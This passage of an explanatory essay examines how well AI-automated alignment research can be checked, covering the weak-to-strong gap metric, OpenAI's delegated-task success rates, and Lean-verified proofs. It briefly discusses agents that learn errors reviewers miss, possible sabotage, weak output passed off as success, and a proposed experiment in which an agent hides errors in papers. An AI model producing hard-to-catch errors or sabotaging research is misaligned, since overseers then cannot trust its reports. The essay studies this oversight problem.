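$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak supervision} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

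Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% under the weak model's supervision, it has recovered three quarters of the gap. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, in which several agents worked in parallel to improve this kind of training. Its developers reported that the agents got better results than people did in a limited comparison.

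Computing this score takes no judgement, but it requires the correct answers, so the experiments have to use questions that somebody can already answer. The method is meant for questions that nobody can answer, and a higher score doesn't show that it will succeed on those.

### Delegated work at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report in the series, estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. By type of task, the agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication,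 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

Communication comes out ahead of code in these figures. If agents did best at whatever is easiest to check, code would be ahead, because people can run it and see whether it works. Agents may be better at communication, or a mediocre summary may be easier to pass off as a success than a broken program.

Deciding what counts as success is also a checking problem. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success for its September figures and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its success rates cover the work that was easiest to judge. People had also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

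OpenAI cautioned in the November report that part of the improvement since March may reflect a change in what researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes this caveat and reports that each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every calendar day. Assuming an eight-hour working day, someone who spent all of it reviewing this output would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Some of the researchers complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone could build on it. TechRadar likewise reports that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. The success rates therefore overstate the saving in labour, because a person may have to look closely to find out which half of the tasks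 succeeded.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest example of a field where checking is easy and reliable. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

One example is OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Over decades, researchers had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. In November OpenAI added an AI-generated proof of the matching lower bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. According to Maier, the November paper comes with a formalization of the exponent in Lean, so mathematicians don't have to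 trust the model or search a long and surprising argument for a gap.

They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they mean. Half of the result is that a fast method exists, meaning that for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $C$ such that, for every size $n$, some circuit with at most $C n^{9/4+\varepsilon}$ operations correctly multiplies every pair of $n$-by-$n$ matrices. If someone accidentally wrote that for every pair of matrices there is some such circuit, the statement would be true but trivial, because the circuit could have the entries of that one product built in and do no arithmetic. Lean would accept a proof of it. A reader also has to check what the definitions count as an operation, what kinds of numbers the matrices may contain, and whether the proof relies on any extra axioms.

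This is careful work for a specialist, but the statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof.

Proof checkers help alignment research only where its claims are mathematical. Lean would not have accepted the faulty first proof of the theorem about prover-estimator debate, but it could not establish whether the arguments in a real debate are stable, as the theorem requires. Nor can Lean check a proof that a model is honest, because nobody has stated that claim formally. Carlsmith notes that when conceptual alignment research uses mathematics, its main contribution is usually the claim that a formal system captures something important. People have to judge that claim without a proof checker.

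### How much of alignment research is easy to check

Nobody has measured what share of alignment research has outcomes that people can easily check, and opinions differ. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* describes many alignment research tasks as plausibly typical of software and machine learning engineering, such as debugging complex programs and finding good training data. Carlsmith assumes that developers will need both empirical and conceptual research, but suggests that automating the conceptual part may mostly require empirical work, such as experiments on how well assisted judges perform and how AI behaviour carries over to new situations.

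In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader objected that work on making AI more capable will always have an advantage over alignment research, because its success eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue and developers can try again after a failure. Alignment, in the reader's view, depends on human judgement that may be faulty, and a failure could be permanent. The reader concluded that alignment research might be inherently harder to automate.

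Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think that alignment research is full of fuzzy tasks and that people's judgement is systematically wrong on many of them. Even work that looks crisp involves fuzzy judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the situation and how to interpret what happens. Their argument holds even without sabotage, because an agent that learned from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Some of its mistakes will also be unlike any a person would make. For example, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

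The hardest task is to combine the results into one estimate of whether the next AI system is safe. Suppose ten papers each conclude that it is, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rest on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least one in ten. A reviewer could check each paper correctly and still wrongly treat their errors as independent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that debate and recursive reward modeling have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence. Africa describes a similar problem in research on debate at Google DeepMind, where the juries turned out to be too correlated. That research went slowly even with strong teams and automation.

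So far, their prediction that AI systems' errors will be harder to catch than people's rests on argument and examples. Alignment researchers, like physicists, could find and correct many errors through further experiments, as long as nobody made an irreversible decision based on those errors first. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes could make people complacent just as the stakes rise.

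Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to test the checking claim on this kind of work. In one, a team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. In another, non-experts would judge work with AI assistance, and experts who can judge it reliably would supply the correct answers.
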